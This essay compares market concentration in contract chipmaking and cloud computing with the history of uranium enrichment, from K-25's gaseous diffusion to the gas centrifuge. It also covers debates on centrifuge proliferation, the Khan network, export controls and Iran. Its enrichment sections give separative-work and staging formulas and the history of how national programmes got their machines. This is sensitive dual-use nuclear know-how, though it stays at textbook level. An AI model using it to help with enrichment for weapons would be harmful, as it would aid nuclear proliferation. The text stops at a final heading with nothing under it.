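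Money alone is not enough to enter chipmaking. ICLE says that around a dozen Chinese factory projects collapsed after spending an estimated $50–100 billion without earning any revenue, because they lacked the know-how and the suppliers. Rapidus, a newer company in Japan, has yet to prove that it can make leading-edge chips commercially.

Even the American military, one of the most important early buyers of computing, now has little influence as a customer. IDA, a research institute that advises the US government, cites a study that puts the military's share of the chip market at less than 1 per cent. IDA says the Defense Department's programmes to guarantee a trusted supply of chips are increasingly hard to sustain.

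### How many designers came to share a few factories

In the 1980s most chip companies made the chips they designed in their own factories. An engineer with an idea for a chip needed a factory or a job at a company that had one. TSMC changed this in 1987 by offering to make chips for anyone, and SVMI's *Foundry Wars Begin* dates the start of the contract manufacturing industry to that year.

An invented example shows why sharing a chip factory is attractive. Suppose a factory costs $20 billion, lasts five years and can process 300,000 wafers (the silicon discs that are cut into chips) a year. The factory costs $4 billion a year whether or not it is busy. A company that needs only 30,000 wafers a year would pay about $133,000 per wafer before buying any materials. If ten such companies share the factory, each pays about $13,300 per wafer.

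Sharing also keeps the factory busy, because customers' orders rise and fall at different times. In the second quarter of 2026, processors for AI servers kept TSMC's 5nm, 4nm and 3nm lines full while Apple's suppliers stocked up for a new iPhone, according to the research firm TrendForce, cited in 蘇 (2026), *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*.

Designing a chip is still expensive, but it costs far less than building a factory. Flamm cites an estimate that an advanced design cost under $30 million in 2004 and $270 million in 2014. A start-up can sometimes raise that much, but it is unlikely to raise $20 billion. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) calls design "primarily an intellectual task", which needs good engineers and software more than buildings. According to ICLE, the number of specialised design companies has grown from dozens to thousands. By 2015 companies without factories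 accounted for a quarter of the world's chip sales.

But chip designers rely on the same few suppliers. CSIS's *Mapping the Semiconductor Supply Chain* reports that three firms had about 70 per cent of the market for chip design software in 2021.

Contract manufacturing therefore spread chip design but concentrated chip production. TSMC had a record 72.5 per cent of the contract market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9 per cent and SMIC, the largest Chinese manufacturer, had 5.4 per cent. TSMC's share alone contributes more than 5,200 points to the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, more than IBM's 70 per cent share did. These market shares exclude chips that companies such as Intel make for themselves, but they include older generations of chips, in which TSMC has more competition.

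TSMC's size also helps it stay ahead. Between 2009 and 2024 it usually spent 30 to 50 per cent of its revenue on factories and equipment. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was nearly $40.2 billion, so even 30 per cent would be about $12 billion, more than three times what Samsung's contract business took in. Samsung can draw on profits from its other products, but a company whose only business is making chips for others would find it very hard to match that spending.

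The market for older chips is more competitive. The American Economic Liberties Project (2024), a group that campaigns against monopolies, describes monopoly and huge profits at the leading edge but price wars and thin margins in older chips. UMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, stopped pursuing the newest generations and has made money from older ones for years. SMIC increased its revenue by 20 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, partly because laptop makers were stocking up. Cars and washing machines seldom need the newest chips, so the companies that make them have more suppliers to choose from.

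### Renting large computers again

Cloud computing customers rent computers in a provider's data centre over the internet. As in the mainframe era, many organisations share large installations that belong to someone else. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together received 67 per cent of the $143 billion that businesses spent on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (Haranas, 2026). IBM alone once had about the same share of the computer market.

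A cloud data centre contains thousands of fairly ordinary machines, and its owner saves money by sharing them among customers, which is a different economy of scale from the one Grosch described. Suppose ten companies each need 100 servers in their busiest hour and 20 the rest of the time. If each buys its own, they need 1,000 in total. If their busiest hours never coincide, a shared data centre needs 280, with 100 for the company at its peak and 20 for each of the other nine.

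The saving from sharing servers levels off quickly as a provider adds customers. With ten customers the provider needs 28 servers for each, and with a hundred it needs about 21, but it can never need fewer than 20. Sharing is therefore a better explanation for why companies rent servers than for why three providers have most of the market. Large providers probably gain more from spreading fixed costs, such as writing the software that runs the service and building data centres in many countries, over more customers. They can also bargain for lower prices on equipment and electricity.

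Shares of the cloud market still change. In the third quarter of 2026 Google's share was three percentage points higher than a year earlier and Amazon's was three points lower, and Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026) reports that Anthropic and SpaceX entered the top ten for the first time. A newcomer to the cloud market with enough money can buy servers from the same manufacturers as everyone else, whereas a new chipmaker has to learn how to make chips.

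### Specialisation or power?

ICLE objects to treating any of this as a concentration of power. It argues that chipmakers compete for the whole market with each new generation, and the winner's profits pay for its next attempt. On this view, a high market share shows that a company did best in the last round, and a competitor can still win the next. Intel's loss of its lead is good evidence for this, since few people in 2010 would have expected it.

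Most of the companies that fell behind have not come back. The number of competitors dropped from 25 to three, and a fourth strong competitor would now need tens of billions of dollars and the knowledge that GlobalFoundries decided was too expensive to acquire. Intel said it might cancel its next generation, 14A, if it could not find a major customer. Interest has since grown, and Elon Musk's Terafab project plans to license 14A for its own use. Licensing could let a newcomer skip some of the development, though Terafab has yet to show that this approach works.

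Asked about companies leaving the leading edge of chipmaking, the industry veteran Paolo Gargini told Communications of the ACM, "As long as you have two, it's sufficient". Two may be enough for technical progress, but that is less reassuring for a customer whose second-choice manufacturer produces far fewer working chips.

ICLE's other argument is that TSMC and its customers depend on each other. When Apple asked TSMC to make iPhone processors in 2010, TSMC accepted only half the order and still had to borrow $7 billion and build a factory in eleven months. Apple split its orders between TSMC and Samsung for a while, but its engineers found it "nightmarish" to manage both, and it moved everything to TSMC under a contract meant to ruin TSMC if it failed to deliver. A small design company almost certainly could not demand the terms that a customer as large as Apple can.

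Chip companies can use different manufacturers for different designs, as AMD has with TSMC, Samsung and GlobalFoundries. Moving an existing design is much harder, because engineers fit each design to one manufacturer's process and would have to rework and retest it for another. IBM's customers had a similar problem moving their programs to other makers' computers. Cloud customers can also switch providers, but they must first rewrite any program that relies on one provider's own database or tools.

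ICLE gives three examples of companies that changed chip manufacturer, and two of them weaken its case. Apple left Samsung for TSMC, which added to the market leader's share. HiSilicon, the chip design arm of the Chinese company Huawei, moved to SMIC after American export rules cut it off from TSMC. Only Xilinx, which moved from UMC to both Samsung and TSMC, looks like a customer choosing among competing suppliers.

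HiSilicon's case also shows that specialisation can be a source of power. According to interface, a European think tank, export controls work especially well because no region has the whole chip production chain within its territory. A government with authority over one scarce part of that chain, such as EUV machines or leading-edge factories, can stop companies in other countries from making or buying advanced chips, even if those companies are free to design them.

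## Why did uranium enrichment once need a giant plant, and what made it smaller?

Uranium enrichment became much cheaper to run and no longer needed an enormous plant because the gas centrifuge separates the two main kinds of uranium far better than the earlier process did. Chip factories, by contrast, cost more with each generation.

Natural uranium consists almost entirely of two isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different weights. About 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which has three more neutrons. When a slow neutron hits a uranium-235 atom, the atom splits and releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further atoms. Most power reactors use ordinary water to slow the neutrons, but water also absorbs some of them, so natural uranium cannot keep the reaction going. Their fuel needs 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, according to the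 World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*.

Natural uranium once contained a higher proportion of uranium-235 than it does today. Krass (1983), in *Uranium Enrichment and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation*, explains that this is because uranium-235 decays faster than uranium-238. About 1.7 billion years ago the proportion was slightly over 3 per cent, and a seam in what is now Gabon became a natural reactor.

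### Stages, cascades and separative work

Uranium's isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so ordinary chemical methods cannot separate them. Enrichment plants mostly rely on the difference in weight. They use uranium hexafluoride, a compound of uranium and fluorine that turns to gas at a fairly low temperature. Fluorine has only one natural isotope, so any difference in weight between two molecules comes from the uranium. A molecule containing uranium-235 weighs 349 atomic mass units, and one containing uranium-238 weighs 352.

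A stage is one step of separation, which splits a stream of gas into two parts, one slightly richer in uranium-235 and the other slightly poorer. A cascade is a series of connected stages in which the richer gas goes forward to the next stage and the poorer gas goes back to the previous one. Operators draw off enriched uranium at one end and depleted uranium, known as tails, at the other.

The industry measures a plant's output in separative work units, or SWU. A SWU is not a unit of energy. It measures how much separating a job requires, given the quantities of uranium and the concentrations at the start and end:

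separative work = *P* × *V*(*p*) + *T* × *V*(*t*) − *F* × *V*(*f*)

*V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) × ln[*x* / (1 − *x*)]

*P*, *T* and *F* are the masses of product, tails and feed (the uranium that goes in), and *p*, *t* and *f* are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. The physicist Paul Dirac derived the function *V*, whose value is higher the further the uranium is from an even mixture of the two isotopes.

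A one-gigawatt reactor needs 20 tonnes of fuel enriched to 3.75 per cent, which takes 140 tonnes of natural uranium and leaves 120 tonnes of tails at 0.2 per cent (World Nuclear University, 2025). The formula gives 20 × 3.00 + 120 × 6.19 − 140 × 4.87, or about 121 tonnes of separative work (121,000 SWU). World Nuclear University's rounded figure is 120 tonnes.

An operator can use less natural uranium by doing more separative work. A kilogram of fuel enriched to 5 per cent takes 10.4 kilograms of natural uranium and 7.9 separative work units (SWU), or 9.4 kilograms and 8.9 SWU if the plant extracts more of the uranium-235 from the tails.

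### The plant at Oak Ridge

The first large enrichment plants belonged to the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. The biggest was K-25, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which used gaseous diffusion. Pumps forced uranium hexafluoride against barriers with microscopic holes. At the same temperature, lighter molecules move slightly faster than heavier ones, so they hit the barrier more often and slightly more of them pass through.

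K-25 cost $500 million and employed 12,000 workers, according to the Department of Energy's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Process Building*. The U-shaped building measured half a mile by 1,000 feet. Scott Kemp, who teaches nuclear engineering at MIT, told his students in 2025 that it covered 44 acres and used three times as much electricity as Detroit. That comparison is rough, but K-25's power station became the largest steam electric plant in the world, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

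Builders started work without a pilot plant and before anyone had a barrier that could withstand the corrosive gas. By June 1944 they had finished more than a third of the construction, at a cost of $281 million, and were installing stages without barriers. Krass describes a project with almost none of the usual limits on cost or efficiency, because its only goal was to produce enough material for a weapon during the war.

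K-25's process, gaseous diffusion, was one of three that enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. The other two separated the isotopes, one with magnets and the other with heat, and the government stopped using both soon after the war. Gaseous diffusion then dominated the industry for about thirty years.

### Why the separation factor decides the size

K-25 was enormous because each barrier separated the uranium isotopes only slightly. The separation factor, α, measures how much a stage separates them. It is the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 atoms in the richer outgoing stream, divided by the same ratio in the poorer one. A stage that separated nothing would have a separation factor of 1.

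In gaseous diffusion, the speeds of the molecules limit the separation factor to √(352/349), or about 1.004. Better engineering can make a barrier last longer or let more gas through, but it cannot raise this limit. A centrifuge spins the gas so fast that the heavier molecules concentrate towards the wall, and spinning it faster increases the separation. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) gives typical separation factors of 1.2 to 1.5 for centrifuges.

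Separation factors multiply from one stage to the next, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Separation Theory* explains. The textbook minimum number of stages, *N*, is therefore:

*N* = ln[(*p* / (1 − *p*)) / (*f* / (1 − *f*))] / ln α

Making 4 per cent fuel from natural uranium, which is 0.711 per cent uranium-235, requires raising the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 from 0.00716 to 0.0417, a factor of 5.82. The number of stages needed is the natural logarithm of 5.82, which is 1.761, divided by ln α, where α is the separation factor of each stage. If α is 1.004, ln α is 0.00399 and about 440 stages are needed. If α is 1.3, ln α is 0.262 and 7 stages are enough.

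The formula gives a minimum because it assumes operators draw off no product. A working plant has to deliver fuel, so it needs more stages, about 1,400 for diffusion and 10 to 20 for centrifuges.

When each stage barely changes the gas, a plant needs more stages and also more gas flowing through each one. Each tonne carries forward very little extra uranium-235, so a stage has to handle many more tonnes to deliver the same product. If the maximum separation factor for diffusion had been 1.002 instead of 1.004, a plant would have needed about twice as many stages and about twice as much gas flowing through each, or roughly four times as much pumping in all.

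Compressors use most of the electricity in a diffusion plant because they have to push all of the gas through a barrier at every stage.

| | Gaseous diffusion | Gas centrifuge | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation factor | 1.004 at most | 1.2 to 1.5 | Wood and colleagues |
| Minimum stages for 4 per cent fuel | About 440 | About 7, at α = 1.3 | Formula above |
| Stages in a working plant | About 1,400 | 10 to 20 | World Nuclear Association |
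| Electricity per SWU | 2,400 to 2,500 kWh | 40 to 50 kWh | World Nuclear Association |
| Electricity for 120,000 SWU | About 290 to 300 GWh | About 5 to 6 GWh | Multiplied from the row above |
| Power per square metre of plant | 10,000 watts | 160 watts | Wood and colleagues |

Enriching fuel for a one-gigawatt reactor by diffusion uses more than 3 per cent of the electricity the reactor could generate in a year, while centrifuges use less than 0.1 per cent. Per square metre, a centrifuge plant draws about as much power as an average food services building. Chemistry LibreTexts' *Uranium Enrichment* gives a smaller saving, with centrifuges using 5 per cent as much energy as diffusion.

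### Why the Manhattan Project dropped the centrifuge

Scientists knew about this advantage before K-25 existed. Frederick Lindemann and Francis Aston suggested separating isotopes by centrifuge in 1919. Others tried and failed for years before Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia succeeded with chlorine in 1934. Many scientists at first thought the centrifuge was the best hope for uranium too. In August 1941 the government gave Beams $95,000, nearly four times as much as researchers working on other methods received, according to Virginia Magazine's *One professor put UVA in the race for the A-bomb* (2020).

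In November 1942, the Manhattan Project's committees met to choose between enrichment methods and dropped the centrifuge. The engineering company Westinghouse had built a model, but its parts kept failing because of severe vibration. Gaseous diffusion was also risky, since the group working on it had not yet produced any uranium-235 and doubted that it could make enough barriers before the war ended. The committees continued with diffusion anyway, and the Army cut off Beams's funding in January 1944.

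Reed argues in *Centrifugation and the Manhattan Project* that the wartime centrifuge got further than people usually think. Engineers had tested a full-sized prototype at close to production speed, smaller units had enriched uranium nearly as well as theory predicted, and there were plans for production plants. Waters (2003) reports in *The American Gas Centrifuge* that one wartime machine ran for 93 days, although a longer one failed for reasons that nobody determined.

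A run of 93 days was impressive in a laboratory but too short for a factory. Harold Urey, the chemist who oversaw Beams's work, thought a plant might need as many as 50,000 centrifuges. If each one lasted 93 days, workers would have had to replace more than 500 every day. The centrifuge's separation factor was already good enough, but the machine was unreliable. The government could make up for diffusion's weak separation by spending more on buildings and electricity, but spending more on unreliable centrifuges would only have led to more breakdowns.

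### Zippe's machine

A team in the Soviet Union that included prisoners of war solved the reliability problem. In 1946 Gernot Zippe, an Austrian, left a Soviet detention camp for an institute at Sukhumi on the Black Sea, where he worked under the German physicist Max Steenbeck. In the late 1940s one of the Germans there said that nobody could expect the centrifuge to work on an industrial scale, according to a CIA interview with a returned prisoner (National Security Archive, 2012). But by the 1950s the team had a centrifuge that was far simpler than American or German designs and ran without crashing.

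The Soviet Union released Zippe in 1956, and American intelligence soon found him. He briefed officials in Washington in 1957, and from 1958 to 1960 he repeated his Soviet work at the University of Virginia, where Beams had started. The United States had to learn from Zippe because, as Kemp (2009) points out in *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development*, it had led in centrifuge design but abandoned it while the technology was still immature.

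The government hired Union Carbide, which ran the Oak Ridge diffusion plant, to build on Zippe's results, and a team of no more than 15 people had a small working cascade within 15 months. This was a demonstration rather than a plant, so comparing the team with K-25's 12,000 workers would be unfair. Even so, knowing that a reliable centrifuge was possible, and roughly what it looked like, saved them years of work compared with starting again.

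West Germany and the Netherlands wanted the centrifuge for a commercial purpose, to make reactor fuel without depending on American supplies. In 1970 they signed a treaty with Britain to develop the technology together. The three countries' jointly owned company, Urenco, followed in 1971, and its plant at Capenhurst in England opened in 1976. The earliest centrifuges did 1 SWU a year or less. By 2004 Urenco's best were approaching 100, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

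Even if each centrifuge produces 100 SWU a year, a plant needs at least 1,200 of them to supply one large reactor. But a company can install centrifuges in batches and start selling fuel before the plant is complete. The World Nuclear Association says centrifuge plants are economic at under 2 million SWU a year. The diffusion plant that France opened at Tricastin in the late 1970s had a capacity of 10.8 million SWU a year, enough for about ninety large reactors, and it used most of the electricity from the four reactors next to it.

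Reliability still matters as much as it did in 1942. Commercial centrifuges have to spin continuously for about 25 years, and operators cannot simply slow them down or switch them off when demand falls.

### Why the United States kept its old plants

The United States spent billions of dollars on centrifuges and ended up with no commercial plant of its own. Within ten years of Zippe's visit, American companies had built machines about a hundred times as productive as his. In 1977 President Carter decided to build a full-scale centrifuge plant at Piketon, Ohio. The government abandoned it in 1985, with two of the six planned buildings finished and enough machines for only 15 per cent of those buildings' capacity.

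Waters gives three reasons. Demand for enriched uranium was falling after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, the world already had too much enrichment capacity, and it looked as if lasers might soon separate isotopes even more cheaply. The government chose lasers to replace its diffusion plants, spent about $2 billion developing them and then gave up on lasers too.

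The old plants were also hard to beat because the government had already paid for them. Their owner had to cover only running costs, while the owner of a new plant also had to recover the cost of building it. As a rough estimate, with electricity at 4 cents a kilowatt-hour, a diffusion plant spends $96 on power for each SWU and a centrifuge plant about $2, a saving of $94. But a later American centrifuge project expected to spend $3.5 billion on a plant with a capacity of 3.8 million SWU a year. Spread over 25 years, that is about $37 per SWU without interest and about $100 with interest at 10 per cent, which cancels out the saving.

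A cautious owner could therefore reasonably keep a diffusion plant running, particularly when it had worked for decades and centrifuges lacked that record. France chose diffusion for its new plant at Tricastin in 1973 because the process was proven, although many people already thought the centrifuge more promising. Krass thinks the money already invested at Oak Ridge had discouraged the American government from looking for something better as early as the 1940s, and the reliability of diffusion also influenced other countries' choices.

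Keeping old plants running made sense only while enrichment prices covered the cost of electricity. The spot price fell from $160 per SWU in 2010 to $60 by March 2016, which would not have covered the power in the example above. Tricastin's diffusion plant closed in 2012, and the last American one, in Paducah, Kentucky, closed in 2013. Centrifuges now do all commercial enrichment.

USEC, the company that ran Paducah, began trying to revive the American centrifuge in 1999. It planned a commercial plant on the same site in Ohio, but ran short of money in 2009 and shut down its demonstration machines in 2016. Its successor, Centrus, has since restarted a small cascade there to make more highly enriched fuel for new kinds of reactor. Urenco, a European company, opened a centrifuge plant in New Mexico in 2010, so Americans could buy fuel enriched in the United States.

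## If many states could build centrifuges, why have so few done so?

In February 1960 Algie Wells, an official at the US Atomic Energy Commission, told the State Department that 20 to 30 other countries had the skills to develop the gas centrifuge. The same month Union Carbide, which ran the Oak Ridge diffusion plant, estimated how long a country without nuclear weapons would need to build them using centrifuges. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) describes both papers.

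Union Carbide's analysts had little evidence to work from. As far as they knew, nobody had connected two centrifuges and run them together. But according to Scott Kemp's chapter in Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense*, a 2014 collection of essays on nuclear power and weapons, the Soviet Union had opened a centrifuge plant in 1957, and the United States did not find out until after the Soviet collapse.

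The analysts sorted countries into three classes by industrial strength. Four years later they had better information about American centrifuge research, and Levin, Powers and Von Halle (1964), in *Nth Power Evaluation*, gave longer estimates. (The "Nth power" was whichever country got the bomb next.)

| Class of country | Examples from 1960 | 1960 estimate | 1964 estimate, without American knowledge | 1964 estimate, with American knowledge |
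|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial | West Germany, Sweden | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate | Israel, Brazil | 6.5 years | About 9 years | About 7 years |
| Little industry | Cuba, Egypt | 8 years, with outside help | Could not do it | About 9 years, with foreign advisers and equipment |

Knowing what American engineers had learned saved a country two or three years, so Levin and colleagues urged the United States and its allies to keep the work secret and control exports of advanced machines. Their smaller plant would cost about $43.5 million to build and $4.5 million a year to run, and they thought a poor country would pay that much only if it badly wanted a bomb.

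West Germany had an extensive centrifuge programme by 1960, and three more of Union Carbide's six examples later had their own: Israel from about 1960, Sweden from 1971 and Brazil from 1979. Of the six, only Israel has nuclear weapons. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be as many as 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s, but there are nine today, and only Pakistan made its first bomb with centrifuges. The officials of 1960 were roughly right about how many countries could develop centrifuges, but had much less idea how many would use them to build weapons.

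### Kemp's argument

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that technology no longer holds most countries back. The basic centrifuge is half a century old, and it is much slower and simpler than the ones Urenco uses today. Kemp thinks nearly any state could now make one without foreign help or materials that export controls can block. Better machine tools and computers have made the job easier since the 1960s.

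His evidence is the history of national programmes in his chapter for Sokolski. Twenty countries have acquired centrifuges. Seventeen of them began with small, simple machines that export rules do little to stop, and fourteen of those developed the machines far enough for weapons use without foreign help. Where he knows the dates, countries working alone took just over two years on average to get a machine ready for mass production. Australia was the slowest at almost six years, but its team never had more than six people.

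Other accounts give slightly different totals. Jenkins's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, a review by a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), says thirteen countries succeeded without help. MIT News' *3 Questions*, an interview with Kemp, and Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) both refer to 21 programmes. Kemp's chapter also names 21 countries that sought centrifuges. The extra one may be Syria, which barely got started.

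Kemp's count includes only countries that succeeded, among them most of the world's large industrial economies. It cannot show what share of the remaining countries would succeed if they tried. Kemp criticises policymakers for a similar problem, drawing lessons from the countries that most recently caused alarm, because choosing cases by their outcome can mislead.

Between 1958 and 1960 the US government released Gernot Zippe's reports on his Soviet centrifuge work. Programmes then began in Israel, France, China, Australia, Sweden, Italy, India, Japan and Brazil, and almost all of them started from those reports. Most of these teams were "without foreign assistance" in the sense that nobody was advising them, but they did have a working foreign design. This fits Kemp's wider point, because the reports are still public and no government can withdraw them.

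He then argues that other countries may not notice a centrifuge programme in time to stop it. American intelligence concluded in the 1960s that China had no centrifuges, although China had been working on them since 1961. Libya's programme went unnoticed for about 16 years. Iraq was under suspicion from the early 1980s, yet inspectors learned of its centrifuges only after the 1991 Gulf War. These are serious failures, though most predate good commercial satellite images. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, is more hopeful about detection and cites the probable discovery of a secret North Korean enrichment site.

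Kemp concludes that governments rely too much on supply-side controls, meaning secrecy, export rules and safeguards (inspections to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use). He wants governments to do more to address why countries seek the bomb, by reducing the threats those countries face and making nuclear weapons a source of shame instead of status. His conclusion depends on the claim that many states could build centrifuges on their own, which critics have attacked using the best-known case of a country getting them from abroad.

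### The Khan network

In 1975 A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a Dutch centrifuge contractor, stole designs and supplier information that Pakistan used in its weapons programme. He later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and offered it to Iraq and Syria. Wood and colleagues wrote in 2008 that these transfers had put enrichment at the centre of worries about the spread of nuclear weapons.

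Montgomery, a political scientist, thinks Khan slowed poor countries down, contrary to the usual view that he gave them a shortcut. Khan had stolen incomplete plans for a complicated machine that Urenco had already abandoned. The plans also lacked tacit knowledge, the skill that people pick up by doing a job and cannot fully write down. Nobody could tell the Pakistani engineers why the designers had chosen one material over another. Pakistan dropped a simpler design of its own to follow the stolen one, and took six years to complete its machine.

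Montgomery thinks Khan's failures show how hard it is to establish a technology in a new place. But Kemp, the source of the six-year figure, compares it with the two-year average for countries working alone and concludes that Pakistan would have done better without Khan. His comparison is rough because it sets one programme against an average of others, many of them in richer countries.

The main disagreement is over whether Khan's customers could have built centrifuges on their own. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation summarised by the US Department of Energy's research library, holds that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea lacked the ability to make centrifuges and so bought abroad illicitly. Iran Watch's *Iran’s Centrifuges* likewise traces the start of Iran's effort in the late 1980s to know-how from Khan's network. Kemp argues that Iran and Pakistan already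 had programmes before they received outside help, and would almost certainly have succeeded without it. Neither view can be tested, but the governments themselves evidently doubted that they could do it alone, or were in too much of a hurry to try.

Some foreign help was useful. By Kemp's account, German engineers gave Iraq and South Africa sound advice early enough to speed up their programs. North Korea chose a better Pakistani design than Iran and Libya had, and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. But its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan's help did not make that test happen sooner.

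Khan's help also made his customers' programmes harder to keep secret, because they bought the same parts from the same suppliers and intelligence agencies learned what to look for. By 2000 the American and British agencies knew that Khan was shipping equipment to Libya, and in 2003 the authorities intercepted a ship, the BBC China, carrying parts that the agencies had tracked from the factory. Libya then gave up its programme in return for relief from sanctions and better relations with the West. Montgomery calls the network's overall effect a success for nonproliferation. That is fair for Libya, but harder to accept for North Korea, whose centrifuges are now adding to its stockpile.

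According to Kemp, countries that bought from Khan became dependent on him and easier to catch. He concludes that if governments shut down the black market, the next country may quietly develop its own centrifuge and have a better chance of succeeding.

### Good engineers in bad organisations

Kemp's claim that nearly any state could build a centrifuge is mainly about engineering. He accepts that a state must also know how to run a research programme, and thinks that Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed at this, but he sees them as exceptions. Several political scientists think this failure is common among the governments that most want the bomb.

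Jacques Hymans has asked why so few states have nuclear weapons when the number that could build them keeps growing, and his later work looks at how governments manage their scientists. Montgomery draws on this research to argue that non-military personal dictatorships seem to pursue nuclear weapons more often than other governments and succeed less often. In Pakistan, the uranium programme competed with a plutonium programme, and almost nobody supervised Khan. Libya worked on centrifuges for well over a decade with foreign help and achieved little.

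Poor management is a good explanation for why some countries tried and failed. It also makes Kemp's fourteen unaided successes less important in practice, because a large team whose managers fear their ruler may fail with a design that a much smaller team in Australia could master. But it does not explain why Sweden, Italy and Australia stopped, since all three had capable organisations.

Montgomery also argues from history that new technologies have spread repeatedly since 1945 without causing a rush of new nuclear states. There were at least fourteen transfers of sensitive nuclear technology between 1958 and 2002, and few achieved much. He thinks that every advance meets resistance, first inside the country that adopts it and then from other governments, which tighten their rules after each scare. The record is evidence against predictions of runaway proliferation, but it is weaker evidence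 against Kemp, who also expects most capable countries to stop short of weapons because they don't want them enough.

### Secrecy, export controls and the treaty

The United States began trying to withhold centrifuges from other countries almost as soon as working machines existed. In 1954 Brazil tried to buy three from a firm in occupied West Germany, and the Allied authorities refused at Washington's request, according to Burr (2015). West Germany supplied them a few years later, after the occupation ended. By 1960 a State Department expert described them as slightly obsolete and no cause for concern.

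In 1960 the United States asked Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to classify their centrifuge research. John McCone, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, thought it might be almost impossible to control the secrets but "worth trying". The British warned that enough was already public for someone to build an inefficient machine that could still make weapons material. The West Germans worried that secrecy would look like a cover for a bomb project. The four governments still reached what they later called a gentlemen's agreement, which lasted about fifteen years before Khan circumvented it by theft.

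These controls still forced countries without the latest designs to work with worse machines, spend longer fixing them, or buy through smugglers whom intelligence agencies were watching. Jenkins notes that Kemp doesn't want to abolish controls, and Nextgov reports that Kemp considers them useful for keeping high-performance centrifuges scarce. Controls work less well against a country that will accept a poor machine and wait. After Khan's network came to light, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 required every member state to have export controls, but it doesn't stop a country from building a centrifuge with its own parts.

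The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entered into force in 1970, recognises five nuclear-armed states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections, and in return keep their right to peaceful nuclear technology. According to Carlson (2022), many governments were considering weapons before the treaty, and its membership had become almost universal by 1995. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three developed weapons.

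Jenkins credits the treaty with a good record. He counts only nine members that governments know or suspect did secret nuclear work after joining, and says all but Iraq and Syria chose, or were persuaded, to stop well short of a weapon. That tally must leave out North Korea, which joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Still, a handful of cheats among more than 180 members is far fewer than people expected in the 1960s.

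The treaty leaves a gap for centrifuges because the same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material. A government can build one openly, say it wants electricity, and decide later whether to make weapons. Analysts disagree about whether nuclear power therefore makes weapons more likely. Sokolski argues that a civil programme gives a country a major head start towards them. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) counters that a civil programme makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect and gives the country more to lose from sanctions. Both effects can be real, since a country with reactors has more trained people but also depends on foreign suppliers who can stop serving it.

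### Iran and the limits of force

Governments have tried nearly every means of stopping Iran's programme: export controls, sanctions, sabotage, negotiation and, in June 2025, bombing. Over twelve days Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants. On 12 June, the day before the attacks began, Iran had told the IAEA about another plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June but could not.

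The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. In November, Iran had still not let inspectors back into any of the sites that the two countries had bombed in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The IAEA told its members that it "does not know" the exact location of the Isfahan enrichment plant or whether it holds nuclear material. Diplomats have said they believe the plant is in a tunnel network that was among the 2025 targets.

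The IAEA's ignorance supports Kemp's warning about how much any response depends on finding the site, though it does not prove that Iran has a working plant, and American or Israeli intelligence may know more than the inspectors do. Kemp also argued in 2014 that bombing works best against countries that cannot rebuild on their own. Syria's programme ended after Israel destroyed its reactor in 2007, because Syria had relied on North Korea to build it. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq became keener on the bomb and turned to centrifuges without anyone noticing. Iran can make its own centrifuges, so it looks more like Iraq in this respect, though it has been attacked on a far greater scale.

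### Why capable countries stopped

Most countries that mastered the centrifuge did not build a bomb. Kemp told MIT News that they seem satisfied with having the ability in case they need it later. Many depend on the United States for trade and protection, and building a weapon would put both at risk for little gain if nobody is threatening them. Montgomery lists Japan, Sweden, Switzerland, Australia and West Germany among the countries that explored nuclear weapons without a clear reason to continue. Brazil and Argentina went somewhat further before they stopped.

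A country that protects another gains influence over its choices. Taiwan and South Korea both had weapons programmes and gave them up under political pressure. Both relied for their security on a strong opponent of proliferation. Similar pressure failed with Pakistan and Iran, which did not rely on such a protector.

Motive is hard to measure because governments rarely admit to wanting a bomb, or explain honestly why they don't. It is also easy to infer a country's motive after the fact from whether it stopped or continued. Taiwan and South Korea are useful cases because the pressure came before the change. In both, outsiders changed a capable country's mind without taking away its engineers' knowledge, as Kemp recommends.

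Countries that did want a bomb could use plutonium instead of enriched uranium. In 1964 Levin and colleagues thought an intermediate country seeking a few secret weapons would find plutonium from a reactor the surer choice, because the method was already in the open literature. Plutonium became harder to get in the 1970s, when the United States campaigned against reprocessing, the chemical step that extracts it from spent fuel. According to Kemp, every country that has sought nuclear weapons since 1975 has at least considered the centrifuge. Old figures on how few countries chose it may therefore understate its appeal today.

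### Why most countries buy their reactor fuel

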